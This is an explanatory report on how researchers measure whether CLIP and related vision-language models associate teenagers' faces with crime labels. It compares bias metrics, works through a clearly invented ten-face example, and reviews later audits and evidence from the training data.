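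White boys would have lacked both a good race label and an age label, since "person" scored higher than the race phrases for at least 40% of White males in every age band. If missing labels caused the results, White boys should have had some of the highest crime-label rates in the original run, and adding "child" should have lowered those rates a great deal. OpenAI published no breakdown that would show whether this happened.

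### Who would think to add "child"?

In the announcement, OpenAI's researchers concluded from the rerun that the way developers design their classes "can heavily influence both model performance and model biases". Adding one word to the list of labels had greatly changed the results for children, with the same model and the same pictures. OpenAI's *Model Card*, the document that accompanies the downloadable model, therefore treats all deployed uses as out of scope. It also advises against using CLIP even for image search in a restricted setting without thorough testing on a fixed set of labels.

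Users who choose their own labels may not know which one is missing. Agarwal and colleagues added "child" after the original run showed that people under 20 were the worst affected, which they could see only because FairFace includes ages. A shopkeeper who asks CLIP to choose between "customer" and "thief" has no breakdown by age and no obvious reason to add "child". The download page for ViT-B/32 shows more than 23 million downloads in a single month, and OpenAI has no way to check which labels those users choose.

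Adding labels also helps only the groups that someone thought to add labels for. Adding "child" barely changed the results for people in their forties and fifties, who had the highest combined rates in the rerun. The label would not help young people in a photo search either, because a search for "criminal" has no competing label for a young face to match instead.

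## How else can an association with crime be measured?

OpenAI's researchers counted how often a crime label came top. Other researchers rank faces by their similarity with a crime word or average the similarities within each group, and these methods can disagree about the same faces. Ten invented photographs show how. For each one, CLIP has only two labels to choose from, "a photo of a criminal" and "a photo of a person":

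| Face | Similarity with "criminal" | Similarity with "person" | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young 1 | 0.250 | 0.240 | criminal |
| Young 2 | 0.210 | 0.205 | criminal |
| Young 3 | 0.208 | 0.204 | criminal |
| Young 4 | 0.206 | 0.212 | person |
| Young 5 | 0.206 | 0.211 | person |
| Adult 1 | 0.230 | 0.226 | criminal |
| Adult 2 | 0.228 | 0.236 | person |
| Adult 3 | 0.226 | 0.235 | person |
| Adult 4 | 0.224 | 0.233 | person |
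| Adult 5 | 0.222 | 0.230 | person |

### The crime-label rate

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, define the rate for a group $g$, in simplified notation, as

$$p_g = \frac{m_g}{n_g}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of images of group $g$, and $m_g$ is the number of those whose top label is a crime label. In the invented data, the rate is 3 out of 5 (60%) for young people and 1 out of 5 (20%) for adults.

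This measure is the closest to what people see when they use CLIP to sort pictures. Its main weakness is that it depends on the competing labels, as the rerun with "child" showed. It also counts only the top-scoring label, however small its lead. Agarwal and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their test on members of Congress by counting every label above a probability threshold, but the result then depends on the threshold. "Prisoner" and "mobster" appeared for men at 0.5% but not at 4%.

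### Skew and harm rate

One way to compare two rates is to subtract them. Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*, use the largest absolute difference between any two groups' rates, which they call demographic disparity. Al Sahili and colleagues use a relative difference instead, which they call Max Skew. For groups $A$ and $B$ it is

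$$S_{A,B} = \max\left(\left|\frac{p_A - p_B}{p_B}\right|, \left|\frac{p_B - p_A}{p_A}\right|\right)$$

OpenAI's rates of 18% for people under 20 and 12% for adults differ by 6 percentage points. Dividing 0.06 by 0.12 gives 0.5, and dividing it by 0.18 gives 0.33. Max Skew is the larger result, 0.5, which means young people got crime labels 50% more often than adults. If the adult rate was about 14%, as OpenAI's age table implies, Max Skew falls to 0.29. For the ten invented faces, Max Skew is 2.0.

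A skew of 0.5 could also come from rates of 0.3% and 0.2%, which would matter much less in practice. Because the formula takes absolute values, it doesn't show which group had the higher rate. It also has no upper limit, and it divides by zero if one group's rate is zero, as OpenAI reported for people over 70.

When there are more than two groups, Al Sahili and colleagues average the skew over all pairs, so one group with a very low rate can dominate the result. On OpenAI's race figures, this average is about 4.5. The six pairs that include East Asian faces, whose rate was 1.3%, account for three quarters of the total, and the average without them is 1.5. An average over FairFace's nine age bands could depend just as heavily on the few images of people over 70.

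Al Sahili and colleagues therefore report skew together with the harm rate, the share of all images that get a harmful label:

$$h = \frac{\sum_g m_g}{\sum_g n_g}$$

where the sums run over all the groups. The harm rate is 40% for the invented faces, and OpenAI's published figures imply 13% to 15% for its crime labels. A low harm rate can hide a small group that gets most of the labels. The harm rate also depends on who is in the dataset. With eight young faces and two adults, the same group rates would give 52% instead of 40%.

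### Ranking a pool of faces

In a retrieval test, the researcher ranks a pool of faces by their similarity with a phrase such as "a photo of a criminal" and looks at who comes first. There are no competing labels. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, devised the usual measure for LinkedIn's search for job candidates:

$$\text{Skew}_g@k = \ln\frac{\text{share of group } g \text{ among the first } k \text{ results}}{\text{desired share of group } g}$$

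The desired share is often the group's share of the pool. Because skew is a logarithm, twice the desired share and half of it produce scores of equal size and opposite sign. For example, if 20 of the first 100 candidates are men and the desired number is 40, the skew for men is ln 0.5, or −0.69. (The paper gives −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm.) A high rank is an advantage on LinkedIn but a harm in a search for "criminal", where a positive skew is therefore bad for the group.

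MaxSkew@k is the highest skew of any group. The Max Skew of Al Sahili and colleagues is a different measure that compares two groups' label rates, so their values aren't comparable.

Half of the invented pool is young. The face closest to "criminal" is Young 1, so the skew for young people at $k = 1$ is ln(1/0.5), or 0.69. Adults 1 and 2 come next, so at $k = 3$ young people have a third of the places and a skew of −0.41. The positive skew at $k = 1$ came from a single unusual face.

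Geyik and colleagues offer another measure that covers the whole list, called normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence:

$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\sum_g p_i(g)\ln\frac{p_i(g)}{q(g)}$$

Here $p_i(g)$ is the group's share of the first $i$ results, $q(g)$ is its desired share, and $Z$ is the sum of the weights $1/\log_2(i+1)$, which make early results count more. NDKL doesn't require choosing $k$, but it is never negative, so it can't show which group the ranking favours.

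In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) retrieved the 100 FairFace images closest to each of several hundred words, including "criminal" and "terrorist". They compared races and genders without adjusting for the make-up of the pool, because FairFace is roughly balanced on both. Comparing ages does require that adjustment, because a random draw of 100 FairFace images would contain about 25 people under 20. About 11 of them would be teenagers, though that number could easily range from 5 to 17 by chance. They also summarised each search by its normalised entropy, which is 1 when every group has an equal share. With two groups, under-20s and everyone else, a random draw would score only about 0.81 and look biased.

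### Comparing average similarities

A researcher can also skip labels and rankings and compare the two groups' average similarity with a crime phrase. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* uses this method to compare women with men. For young faces $Y$, adult faces $A$ and a phrase $c$, the formula is

$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in Y}\cos(x,c) - \text{mean}_{x \in A}\cos(x,c)}{\text{std}_{x \in Y \cup A}\cos(x,c)}$$

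The standard deviation in the denominator measures how much the similarities vary across all the faces, so $d$ is the gap between the groups in units of that spread.

In the invented data, the average similarity with "criminal" is 0.216 for young people and 0.226 for adults. The standard deviation is 0.0132, so $d$ is −0.76. Young people's faces are less similar to "criminal" on average than adults' faces, even though young people got the crime label three times as often.

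This is because the adults' photographs also match "person" better. Subtracting each face's similarity with "person" first changes the averages to +0.0016 for young people and −0.0060 for adults, and $d$ to +1.12, so the choice of baseline reverses the result. Forced choice between only two labels makes the same subtraction, but keeps only whether each face's difference is positive or negative.

The method comes from psychology. The Implicit Association Test times how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories. As Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, recount, Caliskan and colleagues adapted it in 2017 to word embeddings, using cosine similarities in place of reaction times. Later researchers extended it to sentences and images. The full version compares two groups on two sets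 of words:

$$s(x) = \text{mean}_{a \in C}\cos(x,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in N}\cos(x,b)$$

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in Y}\,s(x) - \text{mean}_{x \in A}\,s(x)}{\text{std}_{x \in Y \cup A}\,s(x)}$$

For this topic, $C$ would contain crime words and $N$ the words to compare them with. With "criminal" in $C$ and "person" in $N$, the measure gives the +1.12 above.

The second set is hard to choose. Using "police officer" as the opposite of "criminal" would make young faces look relatively criminal, because "police officer" also suggests an adult. Hausladen and colleagues avoided opposites in their version of the test, because words that are opposites in English may not be opposites in CLIP's embedding space.

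A large $d$ can also come from a small difference in similarity. With a spread as small as in Wolfe and colleagues' blended portraits, a difference of 0.003 between two groups would give a $d$ of about 0.4 to 0.5. In a forced choice, a rise of 0.003 would increase the odds of "criminal" against another label by about 35%. Whether that changes which label is chosen depends on how close the two labels were.

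The result can also depend on whether pictures or words represent the groups. Ghate and colleagues tested 131 CLIP models for associations between age and pleasantness. On average, the models associated pleasantness more with young people than with old people when words represented the groups, but more with old people when photographs did. They suggest that the names used to represent old people may be too rare for the models to represent well. Although they did not test associations with crime, their result shows that an age bias found with words may not carry over to faces.

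### Changing only the age

None of these measures can show that age itself causes a difference, because young people and adults in ordinary photographs also differ in other ways. One solution is to make artificial faces and change one feature at a time. The set used by Hausladen and colleagues starts from 100 generated faces, each with six versions, a man and a woman of each of three races. Each version was then edited in steps to change its age, smile, lighting and pose, which produced 18,000 images. Human raters checked that the edits had the intended effect and left the apparent identity unchanged.

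A test for crime could then compare each face with itself:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\Delta(x_i^{\text{young}}) - \Delta(x_i^{\text{adult}})\right]$$

where $\Delta$ is the similarity with a crime phrase minus the similarity with a neutral one, and the two images show the same artificial person at different ages. A positive $\delta$ would mean that making a face younger moves it closer to the crime phrase. Hausladen and colleagues used absolute differences when they compared age with smiling and lighting, so that comparison shows how much each feature matters but not in which direction.

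Such a test needs many different faces. In the experiment, swapping one artificial person for another of the same race and gender changed the scores more than changing age, race or gender did. The images that varied age also all had the same expression, lighting and pose, so they can't show whether age matters more in, for example, a frowning face. A generator that makes a face younger may also change the hair or make-up, if those are associated with youth in its training images.

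### What else differs between age groups

Image quality and pose can distort a comparison even after subtracting a neutral phrase. When lighting changed in the artificial faces, the scores for flattering and unflattering words rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.93, and when pose changed the correlation was 0.79. Hausladen and colleagues conclude that lighting and pose affect how easily CLIP can process a face. If the adults in a dataset have sharper, better-lit portraits, they may score higher on both "criminal" and "honest".

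Clothing and background matter too. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) measured bias in 29 CLIP models on a collection of photographs of people and on clusters of similar pictures within it, such as sports or guitars. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias on the whole collection had the highest on the guitar pictures. Across all 29 models, gender bias on the sports pictures was almost uncorrelated with gender bias overall (−0.01). So if a dataset shows teenagers mostly on football pitches and adults mostly in offices, a difference in their association with crime may partly reflect the setting. FairFace's tight crops remove most of the background, but not hats or collars.

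Annotators guessed the ages in FairFace. Random mistakes would make neighbouring age bands look more alike than they are, and systematic mistakes could distort the results more. For example, if annotators tend to put bearded or stern-looking seventeen-year-olds in the 20–29 band, and CLIP matches such faces with "criminal", the labels would hide part of any association between teenagers and crime.

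The wording of the prompt can also refer to age. Hamidieh and colleagues' list of crime words includes "delinquent", which often refers to young offenders, so a young face could match it because of age alone. Using several crime words helps, but averaging their results can hide opposite associations. Ali and colleagues criticise an earlier study of gender for this, because the average looks neutral if "home-maker" returns mostly women and "technician" mostly men. Similarly, "thief" might be associated more with young people and "fraudster" more with adults.

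Age bands with few images are more likely to have extreme rates by chance, so a measure that picks out the largest gap among nine bands will tend to pick out the bands with the fewest images. A confidence interval for each band would show how uncertain its rate is.

### Do the measures predict what happens in use?

Association scores predict retrieval results fairly well when people use CLIP unmodified. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, tested two of OpenAI's CLIP models and BLIP-2. In one experiment, they scored each face by how much closer it was to 25 pleasant words than to 25 unpleasant ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 best-matching words for that face and averaged the words' pleasantness. The average correlation between the two scores was 0.83 across all 114 analyses of this kind. They avoided FairFace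 because its images are noisy and the people in them didn't state their own race or gender.

A high correlation is not very surprising, since both scores come from the same cosine similarities. The researchers calculated it separately within each group, for example among 1,000 images of Black women, so it shows that the test predicts which faces in a group will retrieve unpleasant words. It doesn't directly show that a gap between two groups on the test will also appear in retrieval. They did not test crime words or age.

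The measures are much worse at predicting bias once developers build CLIP into a larger system. Ramos and colleagues connected ten CLIP models of similar accuracy to the same language model and trained the connection to caption pictures and answer questions about them. They then compared bias before and after this training in 28 combinations of measure, task and group. The strongest correlation was 0.61, and none was statistically significant. With only ten models, the experiment could have missed a moderate link. But the ten models' representations also became much more alike during the training, which would explain why their original differences mattered so little. The study looked at gender, skin tone and ethnicity, so it is unknown whether an association between young faces and crime would survive the same training.

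### Which measure suits which question?

Ali and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on the system's purpose. If a system makes decisions about individuals, its results should not depend on the group they belong to. If a system picks pictures to illustrate a profession, the user may want every group to appear equally often, whatever its share of the image pool. They place the choice between "criminal" and "innocent person" in the first category, so every group should have the same crime-label rate.

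| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How often would a particular product label teenagers as criminals? | The crime-label rate for teenagers, using the product's own labels and typical images |
| Do young people get crime labels more often than adults? | Both groups' rates, with the difference, the skew and the harm rate |
| Whose faces would a search for "criminal" return? | Skew@k at several values of k, with each age group's share of the pool as its desired share |
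| Do young faces lie closer to crime words than adult faces do? | The standardised difference, with a neutral phrase as the baseline |
| Is age itself the cause? | Pairs of controlled images that differ only in age |

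## Have later studies found the link for young people?

Only one later study appears to have published crime-label rates for teenagers, and its result is the opposite of OpenAI's. *Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIP labelled 3.7% of teenagers "criminal", compared with 21.1% of young adults and 23.9% of middle-aged people. Much of this reversal probably comes from the set of labels used, so CLIP may still associate teenagers with crime.

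### A test with "teenager" on the list

Sun and colleagues used UTKFace, a collection of about 24,000 face photographs, each marked with the person's apparent age. They sorted the photographs into five groups: children (0–12), teenagers (13–19), young adults (20–35), middle-aged people (36–60) and elderly people (61 and over). They used the group names as labels, added one extra word, which they call a probe, and counted how often the model preferred the probe to all five labels.

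They tested 15 probes one at a time, so each photograph had six possible labels. None of the labels named a race, a gender or an animal. Five probes were negative ("criminal", "thief", "fraudster", "liar" and "failure"), five were neutral, such as "person" and "citizen", and five were positive, such as "hero" and "genius".

Besides CLIP, the researchers tested three other models. ALIGN is a contrastive model from Google, trained on 1.8 billion image-text pairs. BridgeTower adds layers that connect the image and text encoders. OWLv2 finds objects in pictures from a written description. These are the shares of each group that the models labelled "criminal":

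| Model | Children (%) | Teenagers (%) | Young adults (%) | Middle-aged (%) | Elderly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.1 | 3.7 | 21.1 | 23.9 | 13.7 |
| ALIGN | 0.4 | 6.5 | 34.9 | 44.7 | 10.1 |
| BridgeTower | 0.1 | 2.3 | 16.1 | 16.8 | 3.9 |
| OWLv2 | 17.7 | 56.6 | 52.9 | 29.8 | 38.9 |

The first three models applied the label to teenagers less often than to any group of adults. CLIP showed a similar pattern for "thief", which it chose for 1.6% of teenagers and 7.4% of young adults.

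The paper calls these figures probabilities, but its formula divides the number of images assigned the probe by the number of images in the group. The figures are therefore crime-label rates like OpenAI's, except that the list of labels included only one crime word at a time. The charts in the main text rescale each model's results to run from 0 to 100, and the actual percentages are in the supplement.

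The researchers don't specify the version of CLIP in their description of the models. They used ViT-B/32 to sort photographs by gender and may have used it for the main test too, whereas OpenAI used the larger ViT-L/14.

OWLv2 is the only model that labelled teenagers "criminal" at the highest rate of any age group, but this is weak evidence that it associates them with crime. It labelled 55.1% of teenagers "genius", compared with 47.0% of young adults and 29.2% of middle-aged people, almost the same pattern as for "criminal". It also labelled every person in all five groups "liar" when that word was on the list. OWLv2 normally scores many regions of a picture, and the researchers averaged those scores to get one label per photograph. They consider it a weak classifier of people and left it out of their averages.

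### Why did the age pattern reverse?

OpenAI's original list had no label for a child's age. The list in this test had labels that fit children and teenagers well, but its labels for adults seem to have fit poorly. When the extra word was "person", CLIP scored it higher than every age label for 73.2% of young adults, 56.4% of middle-aged people and 39.2% of elderly people, compared with 17.1% of teenagers and 1.1% of children.

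One reason may be that people often write "child" or "teenager" in a caption but seldom "young adult". The phrasing may also have hurt the adult labels, because the researchers' code puts "a photo of a" before each label. Two of them would become "a photo of a middle aged" and "a photo of a elderly".

If the adult labels are weak, almost any added word should win more often for adults than for young people, and this is what happened in CLIP:

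| Added word | Children (%) | Teenagers (%) | Young adults (%) | Middle-aged (%) | Elderly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| criminal | 0.1 | 3.7 | 21.1 | 23.9 | 13.7 |
| thief | 0.1 | 1.6 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| fraudster | 3.0 | 29.1 | 87.3 | 95.9 | 68.9 |
| hero | 0.0 | 1.4 | 12.2 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| leader | 0.0 | 1.6 | 18.4 | 25.9 | 10.9 |
| winner | 0.6 | 8.5 | 35.4 | 28.7 | 13.3 |

For 12 of the 15 words, including all the positive ones, children had the lowest rate, followed by teenagers and then elderly people. Young and middle-aged adults had the highest rates. Sun and colleagues suggest that these two groups are overrepresented in the training data, and that the models therefore have contradictory biases about them. Weak adult labels would be a simpler explanation, because the models would then choose both "criminal" and "hero" more often.

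The test is thus close to a mirror image of OpenAI's original run, with adults lacking a good label instead of young people.

The race results also changed with the list of labels. In a separate FairFace test that didn't compare ages, Sun and colleagues gave CLIP seven race labels and the word "criminal". CLIP labelled 29.4% of White faces "criminal", similar to their crime-label rate in OpenAI's 2021 test. It labelled only 2.7% of Indian faces "criminal", compared with a crime-label rate of 24.4% in the OpenAI test.

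The choice of crime word matters even more than the list of age labels. CLIP labelled 1.6% of teenagers "thief" but 29.1% of them "fraudster". If "criminal", "thief" and "fraudster" had all been on the list together, a photograph would have received a crime label whenever at least one of the three words scored higher than every age label. The combined rate would therefore be at least as high as the highest single rate and no higher than the sum of all three. It would be between 29.1% and 34.4% for teenagers, at least 87.3% for young adults, and about 3% for children.

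Including a "teenager" label in the list therefore doesn't reliably prevent teenagers from getting crime labels. In OpenAI's rerun with "child" as a label, 14.7% of teenagers got a crime-related or non-human label. Sun and colleagues' figure for teenagers is lower or higher than that depending on the crime word.

### Are crime words different from praise?

Since almost every word followed the same age pattern, a better question is whether teenagers get negative words more often than positive ones, and whether adults do too. Sun and colleagues write that the models give teenagers mostly negative or neutral words. Their supplement makes it possible to check this for CLIP, ALIGN and BridgeTower. Averaged over the three models, the rates are:

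| Age group | Five negative words (%) | Negative words without "fraudster" (%) | Five positive words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Young adults | 19.9 | 14.5 | 27.0 |
| Middle-aged | 21.2 | 14.2 | 33.2 |
| Elderly | 8.7 | 4.1 | 11.3 |

Teenagers are the only group in the table with more negative than positive labels. But half of their negative total comes from CLIP's rate for "fraudster". Without that word, teenagers also got positive labels more often than negative ones, and their balance is not far from that of young adults.

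The results for boys are more suggestive. Sun and colleagues split each age group by gender. CLIP labelled 6.8% of teenage boys "criminal" and about 1.5% of teenage girls. ALIGN labelled 13.9% and 1.2%, and BridgeTower 5.4% and 0.0%. The paper describes ten combined categories, such as "elderly_woman", but the models probably still chose among the five age labels and the probe, because the rates for the two genders average out to those in the main test.

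Teenage boys still got the label much less often than young men did. Compared with praise, though, "criminal" did relatively better among the boys:

| Model and group | "criminal" (%) | "hero" (%) | "genius" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teenage boys | 6.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| CLIP, young men | 30.7 | 26.0 | 25.7 |
| ALIGN, teenage boys | 13.9 | 9.6 | 12.5 |
| ALIGN, young men | 69.8 | 70.4 | 76.5 |
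| BridgeTower, teenage boys | 5.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| BridgeTower, young men | 35.3 | 47.0 | 64.1 |

All three models labeled teenage boys "criminal" more often than "hero" or "genius". Only CLIP did so for young men. This comparison partly corrects for weak age labels, because each word in a given row had to outscore the same five competing labels.

Of these results, this comes closest to supporting a link between teenagers and crime, but the support is weak. "Genius" may simply suggest an older person. The choice of praise word also matters, because CLIP labelled 8.0% of teenage boys "winner", more than it labelled "criminal". UTKFace has only about 4,500 photographs of people under 18, so a gap of a few percentage points among teenage boys probably comes from a few dozen photographs at most. The researchers also used CLIP to identify who was male, by matching each photograph to either "a photo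 of a man" or "a photo of a woman", and neither describes a thirteen-year-old very well.

### Searches for crime words

A search for "criminal" avoids the problem of competing labels. Hamidieh and colleagues ran many such searches on FairFace, which has an age label for every face, but reported the results only by race and gender.

They tested four CLIP models: OpenAI's ViT-B/32, a much larger OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a model trained on face pictures from LAION-400M, and a version of CLIP that other researchers had altered to reduce gender bias. Their taxonomy of 374 words, called So-B-IT, has 28 under criminal justice, including "burglar", "mugger", "gangster" and "shoplifter", compared with OpenAI's three labels.

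The associations differ by race even within the criminal-justice category. In OpenCLIP, the word in this category most associated with White faces was "psychopath", with a standardised difference of 0.32 from everyone else. For Black faces it was "felon" (0.37), for Latino faces "gang-related" (0.20) and for Middle Eastern faces "terrorist" (1.05). Across categories, racial bias was most prominent for religion, politics and education, not for criminal justice.

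The altered model shows why age is worth checking separately. It had the least gender bias of the four models but the most racial bias, and it associated Middle Eastern men with "terrorist" even more strongly than OpenAI's original did. Reducing one bias had made another worse, and the same could happen with age without showing up in a test that reports only race and gender.

Counting the ages of the top 100 faces in each search would give the most direct evidence yet on teenagers, and it would need no new photographs or labels.

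### Image models without a text encoder

In *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*, Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022) tested whether crime labels vary by age in models that can't accept labels from a user. The Meta researchers wanted a test that would work on any image model. They object that OpenAI's test depends on text prompts, which most vision systems don't accept, and that it offers no standard procedure for other researchers.

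Goyal and colleagues compared three ways of training an image network. One network learned from ImageNet's hand-made labels, and another learned to predict the hashtags on billions of Instagram pictures. The third kind learned from unlabelled pictures, and the researchers then trained it further on ImageNet categories so that it could name things. They counted a label if it was among the network's top five and had a confidence of at least 0.1. They argue that such a threshold matters because a system can ignore a label it assigns with very low confidence.

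This test can't confirm or refute the 2021 result because its only crime label was "prison", which names a place. A network might assign that label because of bars or a bare wall behind somebody rather than the person's face.

The age groups are also unsuitable for studying teenagers. One set of photographs came from Casual Conversations, a collection of videos of paid participants aged 18 to 85 who gave their own ages. Its youngest group was 18 to 30. The other set, from Open Images, contains more varied pictures of people, whom annotators had sorted by appearance into "young" (3,754 people), "middle" (23,966) and "older", with no separate group for teenagers.

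The researchers plotted the rate of "prison" labels by age, but they describe how it varied by training method, not by age. On the Open Images pictures, for example, the networks trained on ImageNet's own labels chose "prison" most often.

### An age difference among adults

In the study of skin tone summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hazirbas and colleagues (2024) did find an age difference in CLIP. The model gave harmful labels more often to middle-aged and older adults than to the youngest group, which at first sight also goes against the 2021 pattern.

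Most of those harmful labels were animals, so the result says little about crime.

The study also provides little evidence about teenagers. Its youngest group was labelled "0 to 24", but the images came from the Casual Conversations datasets, whose participants were all 18 or over. The study therefore compares younger adults with older ones and leaves out most of the age range that OpenAI counted as young.

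### Newer models

As of December 2026, no audit of SigLIP 2 or Meta's recent MetaCLIP 2 seems to have reported crime labels by age. The evidence on teenagers as a separate group therefore comes from one study of four older models, which used one set of photographs and one way of wording the age labels. That study found no general excess of crime labels among teenagers, but nobody has published a comparison of similarity scores to show whether teenagers' faces are closer to crime words than adults' faces are.

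| Study | Models | Ages covered | Label set | Direction of the age effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radford and colleagues, original run | CLIP | All ages, with a crime-only rate for under-20s as a whole | 14 race-and-gender labels, 4 non-human, 3 crime-related | Under-20s higher than adults |
| Radford and colleagues, rerun | CLIP | All ages, crime and non-human labels combined | The same labels plus "child" | Under-20s lower than adults overall; teenagers level with people in their twenties |
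| Sun and colleagues | CLIP, ALIGN, BridgeTower | All ages, with teenagers (13–19) separate | Five age labels plus one added word | Teenagers lower than every adult group for "criminal" |
| Sun and colleagues | OWLv2 | The same | The same | Teenagers highest for "criminal", but also for "genius" |
| Hamidieh and colleagues | Four CLIP models | No results by age | None; searches for 28 criminal-justice words | Not reported |
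| Goyal and colleagues | Image networks without a text encoder | 18 and over; also "young", "middle" and "older" | ImageNet categories, with "prison" as the only crime label | No age trend described for crime |
| Hazirbas and colleagues | CLIP | 18 and over, with a youngest group labelled 0–24 | 1,000 everyday categories, "people" and "face" | Middle-aged and older adults higher, mostly for animal labels |

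## Do the training data link teenagers with crime?

Nobody seems to have checked whether the training data link teenagers with crime. CLIP's training data are private, and the largest study of LAION-400M, the usual stand-in, labelled people by gender and race but not by age.

The usual explanation for OpenAI's 2021 result is that CLIP learned a stereotype from the web. On this account, captions pair young faces with crime words, training moves those faces closer to the words, and the link shows up in tests. There is fairly good evidence for every step in the case of men. There is also good evidence that written text links teenagers with crime, but almost no evidence about whether captions do.

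OpenAI's figures also limit how much a stereotype about teenagers could explain. Of the roughly 450 people under 20 who got a crime label in the original run, at least 130 must have been children under 10. That is about 9% of that age group, not far below the adult rate. Web captions presumably don't describe young children as criminals, so the lack of a suitable label explains these cases better. It may explain many of the teenage cases too.

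### Young people in crime news

News is one plausible source of the stereotype, because local American outlets cover youth crime far out of proportion to young people's share of arrests. *The Real Cost of ‘Bad News’*, a report by the Sentencing Project, which campaigns for criminal justice reform, examines six Baltimore outlets in the first half of 2024. Television stations focused on youth crime in 24% to 36% of stories, while under-18s accounted for 5% of the city's arrests, according to Davis Vanguard's *Analysis Reveals Youth Crime News Reporting Led to Poor Public Policy*.

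The gap may be smaller than it looks. Richard Mendel, who wrote the study, gave the media watchdog FAIR a figure of almost 30%, which he described as a share of the stories that identified the offender's age. Reporters may be more likely to mention an age when it is unusually low, in which case young people would make up a smaller share of all crime stories.

Case Western Reserve University (2025) analysed online news in Ohio and criticised local coverage for presenting young people as main drivers of crime, although youth crime has fallen a great deal since the mid-1990s. *Representation Bias of Adolescents in AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) cites research from the 1990s that found most Californian television reports on violence featured young people, and another study that found the Los Angeles Times included adolescents in stories about violence five times as often as adults.

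But CLIP learned from pictures paired with short texts, not from whole articles. Newsrooms often withhold the faces of suspects under 18, so a story about a teenage robber may carry a photograph of a police car. But a teenage murder victim's school portrait may well appear next to the word "murder". So heavy coverage of youth crime doesn't necessarily pair many teenage suspects' faces with crime words, and some of the faces it does pair with them will be those of victims, which CLIP's training loss doesn't distinguish from suspects.

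### What language models learned about teenagers

Wolfe and colleagues provide the best evidence that web text links teenagers with violence and crime. They began with two English word embedding models, GloVe and FastText, both trained on a large crawl of the web. Word embeddings are an older kind of language model that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. For each model, the researchers found the 1,000 words with the highest average cosine similarity to eight words for teenagers, such as "teen" and "adolescent". An algorithm sorted the 1,000 words into clusters, which the researchers then named.

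In GloVe, more than half of the 1,000 words belonged to clusters about social problems. The largest cluster, with 18.6% of the words, concerned violence. Others concerned mental illness, sexual taboos, and risks such as homelessness and dropping out of school.

Most of these words have little to do with committing crimes. Even the violence cluster includes "victim", "bullied" and "suicide" as well as "murder". FastText's 1,000 nearest words included no violence cluster, and only 1.6% of them were in its delinquency cluster, which had words such as "gang-involved".

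The researchers also collected the 1,000 most frequent words that were much closer to "teenager" than to words for children, adults or old people. This time, words about violence made up 27.7% of the list in FastText, where they were the largest cluster, but only 9.0% in GloVe. The prominence of violence thus depends a good deal on the model and the method.

This comparison with adults may exaggerate the link, because the words for adults included "adulthood", "grown-up" and "middle-aged", which crime reports seldom use. A reporter is likely to call a sixteen-year-old suspect "a teenager" but a thirty-year-old suspect "a man". "Teenager" can therefore be closer to "arrest" than "adult" is, even if most of the arrests in the text are of adults.

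Wolfe and colleagues next tested two models that write text, OpenAI's GPT-2 XL and Meta's LLaMA-2-7B. They gave each model 15 sentence openings, such as "At the party, the teenager", and collected 15 continuations of each. Social problems came up in 30% of GPT-2's continuations and 29% of LLaMA-2's. About half of these, or roughly one in seven of all continuations, involved violence. In some of the published examples the teenager is again the victim, as in a story about a boy bullied at home and at school.

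Many continuations read like news reports. Some named a source, such as CNNMoney or the Daily News, and one LLaMA-2 text included a photo credit to Getty Images. This is good circumstantial evidence that the models learned these patterns from journalism, although the researchers didn't trace any continuation back to a training document. The University of Washington (2025) explains in its summary of the study that developers value news as training data because it is often factual, but that news concentrates on bad events and leaves out most of ordinary teenage life.

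### English and Nepali

The association was weaker in Nepali. Social problems appeared in about 13% of the continuations from a Nepali version of GPT-2, and words related to violence made up 10.1% of those closest to "teenager" in a Nepali GloVe model. Wolfe and colleagues therefore doubt that such associations are inevitable.

Culture may not be the only reason for the difference, because the Nepali models learned from much less text, and partly from different kinds of text. For example, the Nepali FastText model learned from Wikipedia, while the English one learned from the wider web, including tabloids and pornography. The Nepali text generator was also smaller, and the researchers noticed that its output wasn't always fluent. A fairer comparison would use the same kinds of source in both languages.

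The researchers also held workshops with 13 teenagers in the United States and 18 in Nepal, all aged 13 to 17, and asked them to complete the same sentences. The teenagers wrote about homework, video games, chores and friends. Fewer than 4% of the American answers and fewer than 1% of the Nepalese ones mentioned a social problem. Crime hardly came up, apart from one mention of shoplifting. The teenagers also rated how well 20 words, such as "rebellious" and "innovative", describe teenagers. Their ratings barely correlated with the similarities in the English models (0.02 for FastText and 0.06 for GloVe).

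Both the American and Nepalese teenagers knew how the media portray them. One American called teenagers "by far the most stigmatized" age group. When asked how AI should describe them, nine of the 13 Americans stressed that teenagers differ from one another, while ten of the 18 Nepalese listed good qualities. These are small groups of volunteers describing themselves, so their answers can't establish how common teenage crime is, but they make it hard to believe that one in seven texts about an ordinary teenager at home, at school or at work should involve violence.

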